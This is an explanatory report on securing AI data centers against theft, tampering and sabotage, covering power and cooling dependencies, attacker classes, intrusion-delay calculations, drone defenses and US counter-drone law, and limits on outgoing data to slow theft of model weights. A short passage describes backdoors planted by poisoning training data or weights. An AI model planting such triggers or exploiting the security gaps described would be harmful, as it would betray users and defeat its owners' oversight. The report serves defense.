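# Security Hardening of AI Data Centers and Its Limits Against Determined Attackers

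## What an AI data center contains and who might attack it

An AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. It connects tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), so that they can work on one model together. An ordinary data center hosts websites, email and business software for many customers, on machines that mostly work separately. The chips and networking equipment in an AI data center cost more than everything else on the site. The research group Epoch AI, in the *Methodology* of its data center database, estimates a capital cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. A gigawatt is roughly Seattle's average power draw. Since mid-2024, the power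 capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The money concentrated in an AI data center attracts thieves, and so do the models that run there. Saboteurs and armies may attack one to cause disruption, because banks, hospitals and government offices increasingly stop working when the computers do. Operators respond by hardening their sites, which means making attacks more expensive, slower or less damaging. How well this can work depends on what a site contains, what the attacker wants from it and how much the attacker can spend.

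### From the grid connection to the chips

Electricity reaches a large site over high-voltage lines. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, a data center of 100 megawatts or more needs large transformers and switchgear, and sometimes a new substation. The substation is an outdoor yard where transformers lower the voltage for the site. Some campuses also run their own gas turbines, permanently or until the grid connection is ready.

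Transformers are among the slowest parts to replace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) reports that delivery times have grown from under a year to more than four years, though elsewhere it gives a figure of more than two. HSToday's *Interdependency* puts the wait for high-voltage transformers and gas turbines at up to two to five years. These figures are rough, but even two years is far longer than a site can run on stored diesel.

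Batteries carry the load for the first moments of a power cut, and then diesel generators, usually in rows beside the buildings, take over. Operators have often bought enough generators to cover a site's peak load, but Epoch AI finds that backup capacity sometimes falls far below the peak, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the commercial reasoning for doing without on-site generation and battery backup for the GPUs at one new site. The grid there is reliable enough that Microsoft expects 99.99% availability (about 53 minutes of outage a year) at the cost of 99.9% (almost nine hours). This trade is sensible for outages caused by storms and worn-out equipment, but a grid's past reliability is a poor guide to the risk of someone deliberately cutting the supply.

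Nearly all the electricity turns into heat. In a current AI site, a rack (a cabinet of chips a little over two meters tall) can hold 72 GPUs and draw more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the usual figure for a rack in a data center without AI work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which flows to outdoor chillers or cooling towers. Some sites reuse the water in a sealed loop for years, while others evaporate it and depend on the local water utility every day. If cooling fails, the machines shut down, and some may be permanently damaged.

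The cooling equipment has to stand outdoors and is large enough to see clearly in satellite images. The operator of a big site therefore cannot count on keeping the site's location secret.

Fiber-optic cables connect the site to the internet and, increasingly, to other data centers. Microsoft has built a dedicated network so that AI data centers in different regions can work as one system. Where several companies share a building, their cables connect to those of telecommunications carriers in a "meet-me room". Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government body for physical and personnel security, advises owners in *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) to treat that room as part of the site's boundary, even though much of what happens there is outside any one tenant's control.

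The data center's halls contain racks of GPUs. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a design in which the 72 GPUs in each rack work as a single accelerator and fast links join the racks into one supercomputer. The training data is stored in a separate facility. Anyone who copies the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can run the model. The weights are in storage when the model is idle and in the chips' memory when it runs.

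A data center also has a management network, which administrators use to start and stop servers, load their software and watch for faults. An intruder who controls this network can control the machines without entering the hall. Building control systems run the power, cooling and doors. NPSA asks owners whether these systems connect to clients' networks, and whether staff operate them from a secure area or from somewhere like the reception desk. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) traces power distribution units, cooling controllers and fire-suppression controls to a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains.

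Much of what keeps an AI data center running belongs to others. The grid, the water supply and the long-distance fiber serve whole regions, and the data center's owner can't guard them or decide how well others guard them. Dave Wulf, an industry figure quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, said that an attack on a water system or a substation could take an AI site down without anyone touching the site itself.

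### Copying, altering and stopping

Attackers target a data center to copy something, alter something or stop the site from operating. These attacks threaten what security engineers call confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. A measure that protects one of these may not protect another, and sometimes weakens it.

Model weights are the most valuable thing to copy. Many of the safeguards that keep a model from helping with tasks such as building a weapon are in the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove those safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Model designs are also worth stealing, and they are harder to protect than a file of weights because the techniques are spread across source code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points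 out that some of these techniques can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Protecting against copying means limiting who has access and how data can leave, and monitoring both closely. Monitoring matters because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

Tampering with a model is even harder to notice. An intruder with enough access could alter the training data or the weights to plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave only on chosen inputs. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) treats this as a realistic result of a breach at a hosting provider. A larger training set does not seem to dilute the poisoned data. Research summarized in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* found that the number of poisoned samples needed stays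 nearly constant however large the training set is. Defenders need records of where data came from, signatures that reveal any change to code or weights, and tests of the finished model. Securing the weights in storage does not help if they were compromised beforehand. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) observes, about AI on small devices, that even an officially released model can contain a backdoor.

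An attacker can stop a site by disabling its power or cooling, without reaching the chips. The defense therefore includes spare equipment, stocks of parts and somewhere else to run the work, as well as barriers and guards.

NPSA gives different advice for forcible attack and for espionage. Against forcible attack, such as theft or terrorism, it recommends deterring intruders, detecting them early and delaying them until help arrives. Against espionage, where guards who arrive after a file has been copied are too late, it leaves out delay and recommends putting barriers, access control and detection as close as possible to what a spy might steal.

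The aims also conflict. Keeping a second copy of the weights at a distant site protects against losing them in a fire, but it also gives attackers another place to steal them from.

Outages and thefts differ most in whether the damage can be undone. In October 2021 a faulty change to network equipment between Meta's data centers took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for more than six hours. Engineers had to travel to the sites, but their repair ended the problem. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that intruders had taken records on millions of federal employees, including fingerprints, which can't be replaced. *Data centre security* (2023), guidance by NPSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes both cases. Stealing a model's weights is more like the second, because the owner can fix the vulnerability but the thief can still make any number of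 further copies. If the field moves fast, weights stolen last year lose much of their commercial value, though a model that could help build a weapon last year can still do so today.

Even a temporary outage can last for much of the chips' working life if a large transformer is lost and its replacement takes three years to arrive.

### The people who might attack

Vandals and activists have little money and usually want to stop a site or embarrass its operator. But they can do damage because so much equipment is outdoors. The American Security Project describes protesters and anti-AI groups who launched homemade explosives at outdoor components such as generators.

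Criminals want money, and may steal hardware for resale, hold a company's data for ransom, or sell data they copy. In principle, that makes them the easiest group to discourage, since they have a reason to look elsewhere if they expect an attack to cost more than it earns.

Insiders are people who misuse their legitimate access, either on their own initiative or because someone else pays, deceives or threatens them. A disgruntled technician with a badge may have no budget and still be closer to the racks than a foreign intelligence service. Industry surveys cited by the American Security Project found insider breaches five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders, though this figure doesn't measure damage. The group also notes that no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Construction gives many more people access. About 3,000 people from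 many different firms were working on one Texas campus in July 2025, and Epoch AI concludes that vetting them all is hard.

Spies work for states and can be patient. They may want to steal model weights and designs, or to gain a hidden foothold that lets them cause an outage in a later crisis. They can also recruit an insider or tamper with a supplier's product, so a list of attackers by type understates what the most capable ones can do.

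Armed forces can bypass most of the defenses a site's owner has built, for example by flying drones over a fence. On March 1, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers able to run AI.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sorts attackers by resources into five classes of "operational capacity" and pairs them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes the range as running from "opportunistic, financially driven criminals" to richly funded state operations. An attacker in the top class has at most about the strength of 1,000 experts, all years ahead of published knowledge,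 who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. It can also draw on a state's legal cover and its power to intercept communications.

A determined attacker here means one with the time, money and will to study the defenses and change plans in response. Most intelligence services and some criminals fit this definition, but a vandal who picks a fence at random does not.

### The vocabulary of protection

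Hardening includes both thickening a wall and changing software settings. The World Economic Forum (2026) uses the term for firewalls and closed network ports on a site's power plant and backup batteries. It adds that these protections erode, so even hardened systems need monitoring and periodic review.

Defense in depth means arranging several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not open the whole site. If each of three layers stops nine intruders in ten, and the layers fail independently, only one intruder in a thousand gets through. But the layers may not be independent. If one stolen administrator account opens all three, they protect the site no better than a single layer would, and one intruder in ten gets through.

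A design basis threat is the strongest attack that a site is designed to withstand, such as a certain number of intruders with certain tools and one accomplice on the staff. The concept is also used to protect nuclear plants. It gives engineers a specific threat to design against and limits the cost of security. The design doesn't cover stronger attacks, so someone has to accept that risk in advance.

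Redundancy is spare equipment, sites or copies of data that take over when others fail. Engineers write N for the equipment a site needs to run, N+1 for that plus one spare unit, and 2N for two complete sets. The American Security Project counts an AI data center as fully fault-tolerant only if the AI hardware itself is also duplicated. At Epoch AI's prices, duplicating the servers and networks would cost another $26 billion per gigawatt, so operators usually back up data but not giant training clusters.

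Availability zones apply the same idea geographically. A cloud company divides a region into zones of one or more data centers each, separated so that a local fire, flood or power failure stops only one zone. Customers who run their service in two or three zones can keep running if one fails. This protection depends on zones seldom failing together, which is a reasonable assumption for fires but not for attackers, who can choose to hit several zones on the same night.

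### Cost, chance of success and loss

Perfect security would mean that no attacker could succeed, whatever their budget. No data center can meet that standard, because an attacker with unlimited money could pay off employees and suppliers or buy missiles. Every bank vault also fails it, so failing it doesn't show much about a data center's security.

Four quantities are useful for assessing an attack: its cost to the attacker (*C*), its chance of success (*p*), and, if it succeeds, its value to the attacker (*V*) and the owner's loss (*L*). An attacker who weighs only money goes ahead when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. The owner's expected loss from each attempt is *p* × *L*. Hardening can raise *C* or lower *p*, while redundancy and quick repair mainly lower *L*. *V* and *L* can differ greatly. For example, a thief can gain a copy of a model that the owner still has, and an army may value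 the message an attack sends more than the damage it does.

An attack on a data center may cost far less than the damage it does. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and idle a $2 billion site for six months to a year. The details were redacted, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If it is right, and the $2 billion is spread evenly over an assumed working life of five years, six idle months would waste $200 million, or 10,000 times the cost of the attack. Even with a 1% chance of success, each attempt would do $2 million of damage on average, 100 times its cost. If the attack were ten times as expensive, the average damage would still be ten times the cost. Stocking spares of the part that takes six months to arrive might help more than making the attack more expensive.

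Calling a system "secure" therefore means little without stating the attacker's budget. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* says that any security claim for a device should state the attacker's time, equipment and number of captured devices. A claim for a data center should likewise state who the attacker is, how much money and time they have, and what would be lost if the defense failed. It should also account for every way in, because *C* and *p* differ between them and a determined attacker looks for the weakest, whatever the owner has spent on the others.

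## Physical protection and the time it buys

An intruder on foot meets a data center's defenses in a roughly fixed order, and each one takes time to get through. None will hold forever against someone with tools, but they can delay the intruder until guards arrive. A layer's value therefore depends on how long it holds and whether anyone has detected the intruder by then. Engineers who protect nuclear sites worked out the calculations for this in the 1970s, and they work well for burglars but poorly for drones.

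### From the fence to the racks

Protection starts with the choice of land. Open ground between the public road and the buildings gives cameras a clear view and keeps a vehicle bomb at a distance, where its blast is much weaker. Industry professionals told Bloomberg Government that companies now consider physical threats when they choose where to build. But a large AI site has to be built where power is available, which may be beside a highway.

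The fence comes next and is a weak obstacle by itself. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, trains people to design protection for nuclear plants. Its exercise *Path Analysis* (2011), set at an invented reactor site, assumes an intruder needs 10 seconds to climb a fence, 45 to 60 seconds to break through a door and 195 seconds to get through a vault wall. A fence is useful mainly because nobody crosses it by accident, so a sensor on it or just inside it gives a fairly clear alarm. In the exercise, the defenders have a 1% chance of detecting an intruder at the outer wall and an 80% chance of detecting one running from the inner fence to the building.

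Steel posts, ditches and rising road barriers keep a truck from smashing through the fence and carrying people or a bomb up to the building. Vehicles with business on the site stop at a gatehouse, where guards check the driver and the load. Guards also patrol, watch the camera screens and investigate alarms. Some sites now have robot dogs too.

A badge doesn't prove that the person holding it is its owner, so many operators add a fingerprint, face or iris check at the building entrance. Behind that there is often a double-door entrance, a small lobby whose second door stays locked until the first has closed. It stops an intruder from following an employee inside, but it doesn't protect against a malicious employee.

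When several companies rent space in one hall, each can lock its racks inside a steel mesh cage. A company with its own building needs cages less and relies more on the doors to each hall. Cameras cover the route from the gate to the racks. They let a guard tell an intruder from an animal without leaving the desk, and the footage shows afterwards who opened which rack, but cameras don't delay anyone.

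The last layer of physical protection covers equipment that leaves the site. Drives fail often in large data centers, and a failed drive may still hold readable data. Operators therefore wipe or shred old drives, preferably before they leave the site, and check each one against a list. This matters for AI because a single drive can hold a very large model. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Encryption makes a lost drive unreadable as long as the key was stored elsewhere.

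Ground-level defenses cost little compared with what they protect. A vendor quoted in Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* put fences, gatehouses, vehicle barriers and related work at $5 million to $20 million, and a security consultant put advanced security at up to 5% of construction costs. Forbes gives a figure of $12 million per megawatt for land, power and buildings, so 5% would be $600 million for a one-gigawatt campus. That is under 2% of the campus's $38 billion total cost with chips installed. Both men sell security, so their figures may be high.

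No federal rule sets a minimum level of physical protection for data centers. Bloomberg Government found that owners, many of them large Silicon Valley companies, largely decide what protection they want, and that the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted to change this. In a shared building, tenants are also responsible for security, which makes it harder to determine who should have stopped an intruder.

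### The delay that counts

Security engineers judge these layers together by whether the delay remaining after the alarm exceeds the time the response needs. Delay before the alarm doesn't count, so a vault wall that takes an hour to cut through adds little protection if nobody hears the cutting. Even a perfect sensor is of little use if the intruder needs only another minute to finish after setting it off.

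A hypothetical site has a sensor on its fence. Once over the fence, an intruder needs 30 seconds to cross the yard, 60 to break through a door, 120 to open a cage and 180 to wreck what is inside, or 390 seconds in all. The site's own guards are 180 seconds away, and the police are 600 seconds away.

| When the alarm sounds | Time the intruder still needs | Guards (180 s) | Police (600 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
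| At the fence | 390 s | 210 s to spare | 210 s late |
| After the yard | 360 s | 180 s to spare | 240 s late |
| After the door | 300 s | 120 s to spare | 300 s late |
| After the cage | 180 s | nothing to spare | 420 s late |

The door is the last place where an alarm gives the guards enough time to stop an intruder. Engineers call this the critical detection point, and sensors beyond it mostly help with the investigation. The police would arrive too late even if an alarm went off at the fence. For them to save the equipment, the owner would have to add more than 210 seconds of delay or detect the intruder well before the fence.

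Real sensors miss some intruders. Suppose the fence sensor detects 70% of intruders and the door alarm detects 90% of those the fence sensor misses. Then 3% of intruders get past both undetected (0.3 × 0.1), and the guards get a timely alarm for the other 97%. This assumes the two sensors fail independently, which they may not in a storm or if one technician has switched off both.

Times vary as well. Sandia's standard way of handling this is the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, or EASI, which Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented as something an engineer could run on a programmable pocket calculator. It estimates the probability of interruption, which *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the chance that the response force arrives before the attackers have finished. With one sensor, the calculation is

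*P*(interruption) = *P*(detection) × *P*(communication) × *P*(arrival in time).

According to *EASI Model*, an appendix to a textbook on physical protection, the first two terms give the probability of an alarm. *P*(communication) is the chance that the alarm reaches the guards as a correct message. *P*(arrival in time) is the chance that the guards' travel time is shorter than the intruder's remaining time, with both times modeled as bell curves. If there are several sensors along the route, the analyst multiplies each sensor's chance of giving the first alarm by the chance that the guards would still arrive in time after an alarm at that point, then adds the results.

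If every time at the invented site varies with a standard deviation of 30% of its average, the guards arrive in time after 99% of alarms at the fence and 92% of alarms at the door. Weighting these by how often each alarm comes first gives 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.27 × 0.92, or about a 94% chance that the guards arrive in time. If one alarm in twenty never reaches them, the chance drops to 92%. With the same sensors and only the police to respond, it is 11%. A perfect fence sensor and a perfect alarm line would raise that to just 14%, because the police take too long to drive there.

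Sandia's exercise shows the same pattern at a hypothetical reactor. With guards 146 seconds away, the probability of interruption is 0.54. Cutting that to 90 seconds raises the probability to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99. These changes fix the weak part of the system. When the students then add a vibration sensor to the inner fence, the probability stays at 0.99 because the sensor improves a part that was already good enough.

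Spending more does not guarantee a better result either. Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, simulated 100,000 attacks for each combination of tactics on another hypothetical nuclear site, where the response took 700 seconds on average. Some sets of sensors costing about $19,000 reached a probability of interruption of 0.98. Sets costing about $28,000 reached 0.98 in some cases and only 0.6 in others, depending on which sensors the designer chose and where they were placed.

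The same simulations give a first idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the site. An intruder who picked a route at random faced a 0.86 chance of interruption, and one who knew the layout and took the weakest route faced 0.83. An insider who removed both the detection and the delay from part of that route lowered the chance to 0.73. These differences are small, and some are no larger than the simulations' own spread of 0.06 to 0.09. They also depend on the site having no very weak route. If one door were much weaker than the others, knowing about it would lower the chance of interruption by far more than 0.03.

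Ozkutuk and Chirayath calculate a defense's chance of success by multiplying the chance that guards interrupt the attackers by the chance that the guards, once there, can stop them. If the guards at the invented site would win half of such encounters, its 92% chance of interruption becomes a 46% chance of success. Two unarmed guards may be enough to stop a copper thief but useless against an armed team.

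The time guards have to respond also depends on the attacker's aim. A thief who wants chips has to carry them out, which gives the guards more time to catch up. In Sandia's exercise, a fuel thief needs another 140 seconds to leave the site. Guards have to stop a saboteur before the damage is done. If someone is copying model weights over a network, the distance from the fence to the rack doesn't matter.

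EASI's accuracy depends on its inputs, and many of them are hard to know. The 30% spread in response times comes from Sandia's tests, but analysts often have to use their judgment to estimate how long a skilled team needs to get through a particular door. EASI also examines one route at a time, so it misses any route that nobody thought of. Many designers of existing sites, for example, did not consider an approach by drone. Mock attacks on guarded sites can reveal such routes.

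### A drone on the same clock

A drone flying at 150 km/h covers two kilometers in 48 seconds. If a sensor detects it at that distance, the site has only those 48 seconds to respond, because the fence, yard, doors and cages do not slow it down. Guards who arrive in three minutes, easily soon enough to stop a burglar, would need the drone to be detected 7.5 kilometers away. Police who arrive in ten minutes would need 25 kilometers. Even if they arrived in time, they could not lawfully stop the drone in most of the United States.

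The sensors that could give the warning each have gaps. Ernst, in *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, a trade article, goes through four kinds:

- Radar picks up drones that send out no signal and works in most weather. It needs a clear line of sight and careful tuning, since buildings and other clutter confuse it.
- Remote ID receivers pick up the identity and position that US rules require most drones to broadcast. They are quick to install and good at identifying hobbyists who have strayed.
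- Cameras and infrared sensors can confirm what an object is and whether it is carrying something, but fog and obstructions defeat them.
- Microphones are cheap and do poorly in noisy places, which must include most spots near a data center's chillers and generators.

Radio receivers can also detect and track a drone by monitoring the signals between it and its pilot, according to the Department of Justice. This method doesn't work if the drone flies a preset route in radio silence.

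Ernst recommends combining several kinds of sensor and using Remote ID as the baseline. Remote ID helps sort harmless flights from the rest but is not meant for catching attackers. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) point out on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that people with bad intentions are the least likely to broadcast who they are.

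Counter-drone systems cost from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the low millions per site, according to the chief executive of a sensor maker and a former executive of a drone-defense company, who both spoke to Forbes. Flashpoint's *Data Center Physical Security* (2026) reports that most data centers lack such equipment, or the training and legal authority to use it, though Flashpoint sells security services and has an interest in that finding. Drone attacks on data centers have so far been rare outside war zones. *Drones over data centers* (2026), from Uptime Institute, an industry adviser, notes that very few drone incidents at data centers have become public.

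Because there is so little time to respond, a rooftop barrier has to stop a drone or make it detonate away from its target, not just delay it. JIATF 401's *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a guide from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, recommends netting or tensioned cables above exposed power equipment, and concrete walls, roofs or enclosures around the most critical systems. These measures need no special counter-drone authority. Ernst favors them because an explosion 20 feet from a cooling unit does much less harm than one on top of it.

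This is convincing for a small drone with a small charge, because a net can catch the drone, tangle its propellers or set off its charge early. JIATF 401 says only that modest obstacles can deter cheap consumer drones and force riskier flights, and it gives no test results for any of the measures. A military attack drone is heavier and faster and carries tens of kilograms of explosive. A net may set off that explosive a few meters early, which would help protect a generator in a steel housing but perhaps not the thin fins of a chiller.

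Concrete stops more than netting does, but it can't enclose everything. An owner can put a concrete box around switchgear, pumps or control rooms, and build thick walls between neighboring generators so that one hit doesn't destroy the whole row. But chillers need huge volumes of outside air and would stop cooling in a sealed box, and generators need air to run and somewhere to send their exhaust. For the equipment that most needs open air, netting and spare units are often the practical choices.

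Screens and tents protect equipment by hiding it. The Pentagon guide has a photograph of tenting over a data center's backup generators. A drone pilot who steers by camera may be unable to tell a tent with a generator inside from an empty one, and decoys add to the confusion. But satellites photographed many of these sites during construction, and those images can still show what the tents now cover. Tents also don't stop a drone that flies to a set of coordinates.

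Burying the computer halls would protect the chips from small drones and, if the halls were deep enough, from much heavier weapons. Cooling towers, air intakes, generator exhausts and the substation would stay on the surface, and losing them would still shut down the site. Burial would therefore do more to limit the owner's losses than to keep the service running, but that may be reason enough to do it because chips make up so much of a site's cost.

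JIATF 401's remaining advice is to look for the pilot. It estimates that people fly most commercial drones from one to three miles away, so patrols and checks beyond the fence may find them. Keeping pilots farther off also strains the drone's battery and video link. This advice is sensible for a stadium on match day but harder to follow at a data center, which needs the same protection every night for years and where other people own most of the land within three miles.

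None of these measures addresses an attack by military aircraft. Brian Levine, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by an F-16. An owner can reasonably include small drones in a facility's design basis threat, but defending against air forces is a matter for governments.

### What US law allows an owner to do

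Private owners in the United States may watch for drones, with some legal risk, but may not stop them. The Federal Aviation Administration treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be the crime of destroying an aircraft. Jamming a drone's radio link falls under Section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids willful interference with licensed or authorized radio communications. Taking over its controls can break computer-crime and wiretapping laws. A former drone-defense executive told Forbes that the rules in parts of the Middle East are more permissive for companies that want to jam or intercept drones.

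Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies could disable drones. Congress then passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which lets state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies do so against credible threats, including threats to critical infrastructure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes the interim rule of July 2026. Agencies need one certificate to detect drones and a second, from an FBI training center, to jam, seize or destroy them, and they may use only approved technology. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added a nationwide permission to transmit that lasts 180 days. If the period began when the FCC released the order on July 2, it ends in late December 2026.

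The new law changes whom an owner can call, but it hasn't yet done much to speed up the response. Only 46 agencies had staff trained to stop drones by July 2026, according to Crenshaw and Roberti, who blame the single training site in Alabama and want the government to open more. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* that an agency also needs money, accreditation and written policies. Equipment also becomes outdated quickly. Charles Werner, who directs the nonprofit DroneResponders, told Wilkinson that police would have to keep changing their tactics as drones change, as Ukraine has shown.

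The FAA has separately proposed letting owners of qualifying critical infrastructure apply directly to close the air over their sites to most drones. A private company now needs a government sponsor to obtain such a restriction, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The FAA's *Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), published in May, lists information technology among 16 eligible sectors, though each site would have to meet detailed criteria and show a need. The FAA assumes more than 9,000 sites and estimates a total cost of $21 million to $31 million a year, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site.

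The FAA states that the flight restriction would create no physical barrier and give the owner no power to detect or disable drones. It would not stop anyone who means harm. Its main benefit is that law-abiding pilots would stay away, which would make a drone over the site more suspicious than it is now. That would help guards, who have 48 seconds to decide what they are looking at.

Even detecting drones has carried legal risk. The Department of Justice had long advised that radar, cameras and microphones, which sense the drone itself, were less likely to raise problems under surveillance law than radio receivers, which may pick up communications between the drone and its pilot. Those communications are covered by the Wiretap Act, which protects the content of messages, and the Pen/Trap Statute, which protects data about them. The Department of Defense's *Guide for the Science of Counter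 UAS Operations* warns that private entities cannot use the exceptions to the second law. Crenshaw and Roberti complained in October 2026 that this could deter owners from using radio detection, while the FAA's proposal would ask them to describe two years of drone activity over their sites, which many could hardly do without it.

A Justice Department opinion dated November 24, 2026 removed much of the doubt about how police can legally detect drones. According to IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026), the department concluded that monitoring the radio spectrum and receiving Remote ID broadcasts generally break neither law, while systems that obtain the content of a drone's communications still can. The reasoning depends mostly on what the equipment does, so it should also help private owners. But the department wrote the opinion for public authorities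 and did not interpret state eavesdropping laws, so a careful owner would still ask a lawyer before using equipment that decodes signals.

Senator Tom Cotton wants to go further and let owners stop drones themselves. The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act*, a U.S. Senate bill with a House version from June 2026, would let trained and certified staff or contractors act against credible threats to sites that the Department of Homeland Security had designated as high-risk, using only approved technology. The bill would protect them from lawsuits and prosecution except for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and would offer $250 million in grants over five years. The powers would expire in September 2031. The bill lists nuclear plants and key parts of the power grid as sites to designate. It does not list data centers, but Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that large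 AI sites could qualify.

Supporters of the bill told CBS News that owners have to secure their sites but often lack the authority to act against a drone. Police can't get there in time to stop a drone that arrives in 48 seconds, so Cotton is right on this point.

The objections concern effects on the surrounding area. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider even the new police powers, because a jammer can also cut off lawful calls and data nearby. It wants a closely monitored pilot program first. Interference would be a greater concern if thousands of private guards had jammers. Guards will also make mistakes. More than a million drones are lawfully registered in the United States and most flights are legal, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Most drones near a data center will therefore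 be harmless, and a disabled drone could fall on people or property. Neighbors may also reasonably dislike private companies monitoring and seizing aircraft over their homes.

The amount of protection the powers would add is less clear than either side suggests. Jamming works best against cheap drones that depend on a radio link, but netting is already legal and offers some protection against those. Jamming works least well against military drones that navigate by themselves, which an owner would need an interceptor or a gun to stop. The case for new powers is therefore strongest for threats between these two, such as an activist or criminal with a good commercial drone and a payload that a net won't hold. A trial at a few designated sites that recorded every use and every mistake would show whether the added protection is worth the interference.

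Meanwhile, owners can plan with the police. Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* identifies joint security planning as the opportunity the 2025 law gives them now. As with the fence and the cage, though, timing matters, and such a plan only works against a fast drone if the certified officers and their equipment are already on site when it appears.

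## Digital and staff protection, and how experts rate it

Fences and guards don't stop a thief who copies model weights over a network or an employee with a valid badge. Protecting against them means controlling which software runs, who can access the weights and how much data can leave. Engineers can measure how long a steel door delays a burglar, but they have no comparable figure for how long a login system would delay a foreign intelligence service. Ratings of digital and staff measures therefore come mostly from expert judgment. The main exception is a limit on outgoing data, whose effect engineers can calculate with simple arithmetic.

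### Networks, chips and keys

An operator can put the chips' data, the administrators' commands and the building controls on separate networks. An intruder who breaks into a customer's program then has no direct path to the servers' management software or the cooling pumps. Separate cables and switches protect better than separate channels on shared equipment, where one wrong setting can connect them.

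Some information still has to cross between networks, such as pump temperatures that engineers at headquarters may want to see. A data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, lets those readings out but can't carry a command back in. Nevo and colleagues suggest the same device for security logs, so that an intruder can't erase the record of a break-in. The operator also has to watch every network for stolen data. Drawing on 21 experts, the think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that weights can leave through the main network, the management network or a covert channel.

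Separating the networks achieves little if the servers run an intruder's software, so modern servers and chips check their software at start-up. When the power comes on, a small program that nobody can change checks the digital signature on the next program, which checks the one after that, and the machine stops if a signature is wrong. The chip also records a fingerprint of each program and signs the record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The owner can then verify remotely what the machine is running before sending it any weights. This is called remote attestation.

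A valid signature shows who approved the software, but approved software can still do harm. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a draft of requirements for the top security level. In it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker could get data out by combining several individually approved operations, and they find that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

Encryption protects weights on a drive or in a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. Anyone who controls the server's operating system may then be able to read them. Confidential computing prevents this with hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to a remote user what software is running. The owner sends encrypted weights and releases the key only after checking the chip's signed record of that software. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that the rest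 of the server can't read and returns only the model's answer.

The experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, though in mid-2024 the technology for GPUs was not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor. Commercial suppliers also do not design their protection to withstand physical attacks, and researchers have broken it with such attacks in laboratories, so for now confidential computing still needs guards and locked cages around the hardware.

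The keys to the weights also need protection, but keeping them secret conflicts with keeping the service running. At SL5, Nevo and colleagues allow no way to recover a lost key. This leaves no recovery system for a thief to exploit, but an owner who loses the key permanently loses the use of that copy of the weights.

### A limit on outgoing data

A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so an owner can slow theft while still letting answers through by limiting how fast data leaves the part of the site that holds the weights. The time needed to copy the weights out is their size divided by the speed of the connection.

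A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out of the data center would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice the theft.

But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Nevo and colleagues note that models still work fairly well at four bits per weight, which halves the size, and that a quarter of some models might already be dangerous. They advise owners to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the stored model. They also suggest much tighter limits than 1 megabit per second. At SL3, one option for giving researchers flexible access caps output at, for instance, 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, a hardware limit of perhaps 5% per year covers all continuous connections.

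| Limit | Whole model (1 TB) | Useful tenth (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5% a year (about 13 kilobits per second) | 20 years | 2 years |
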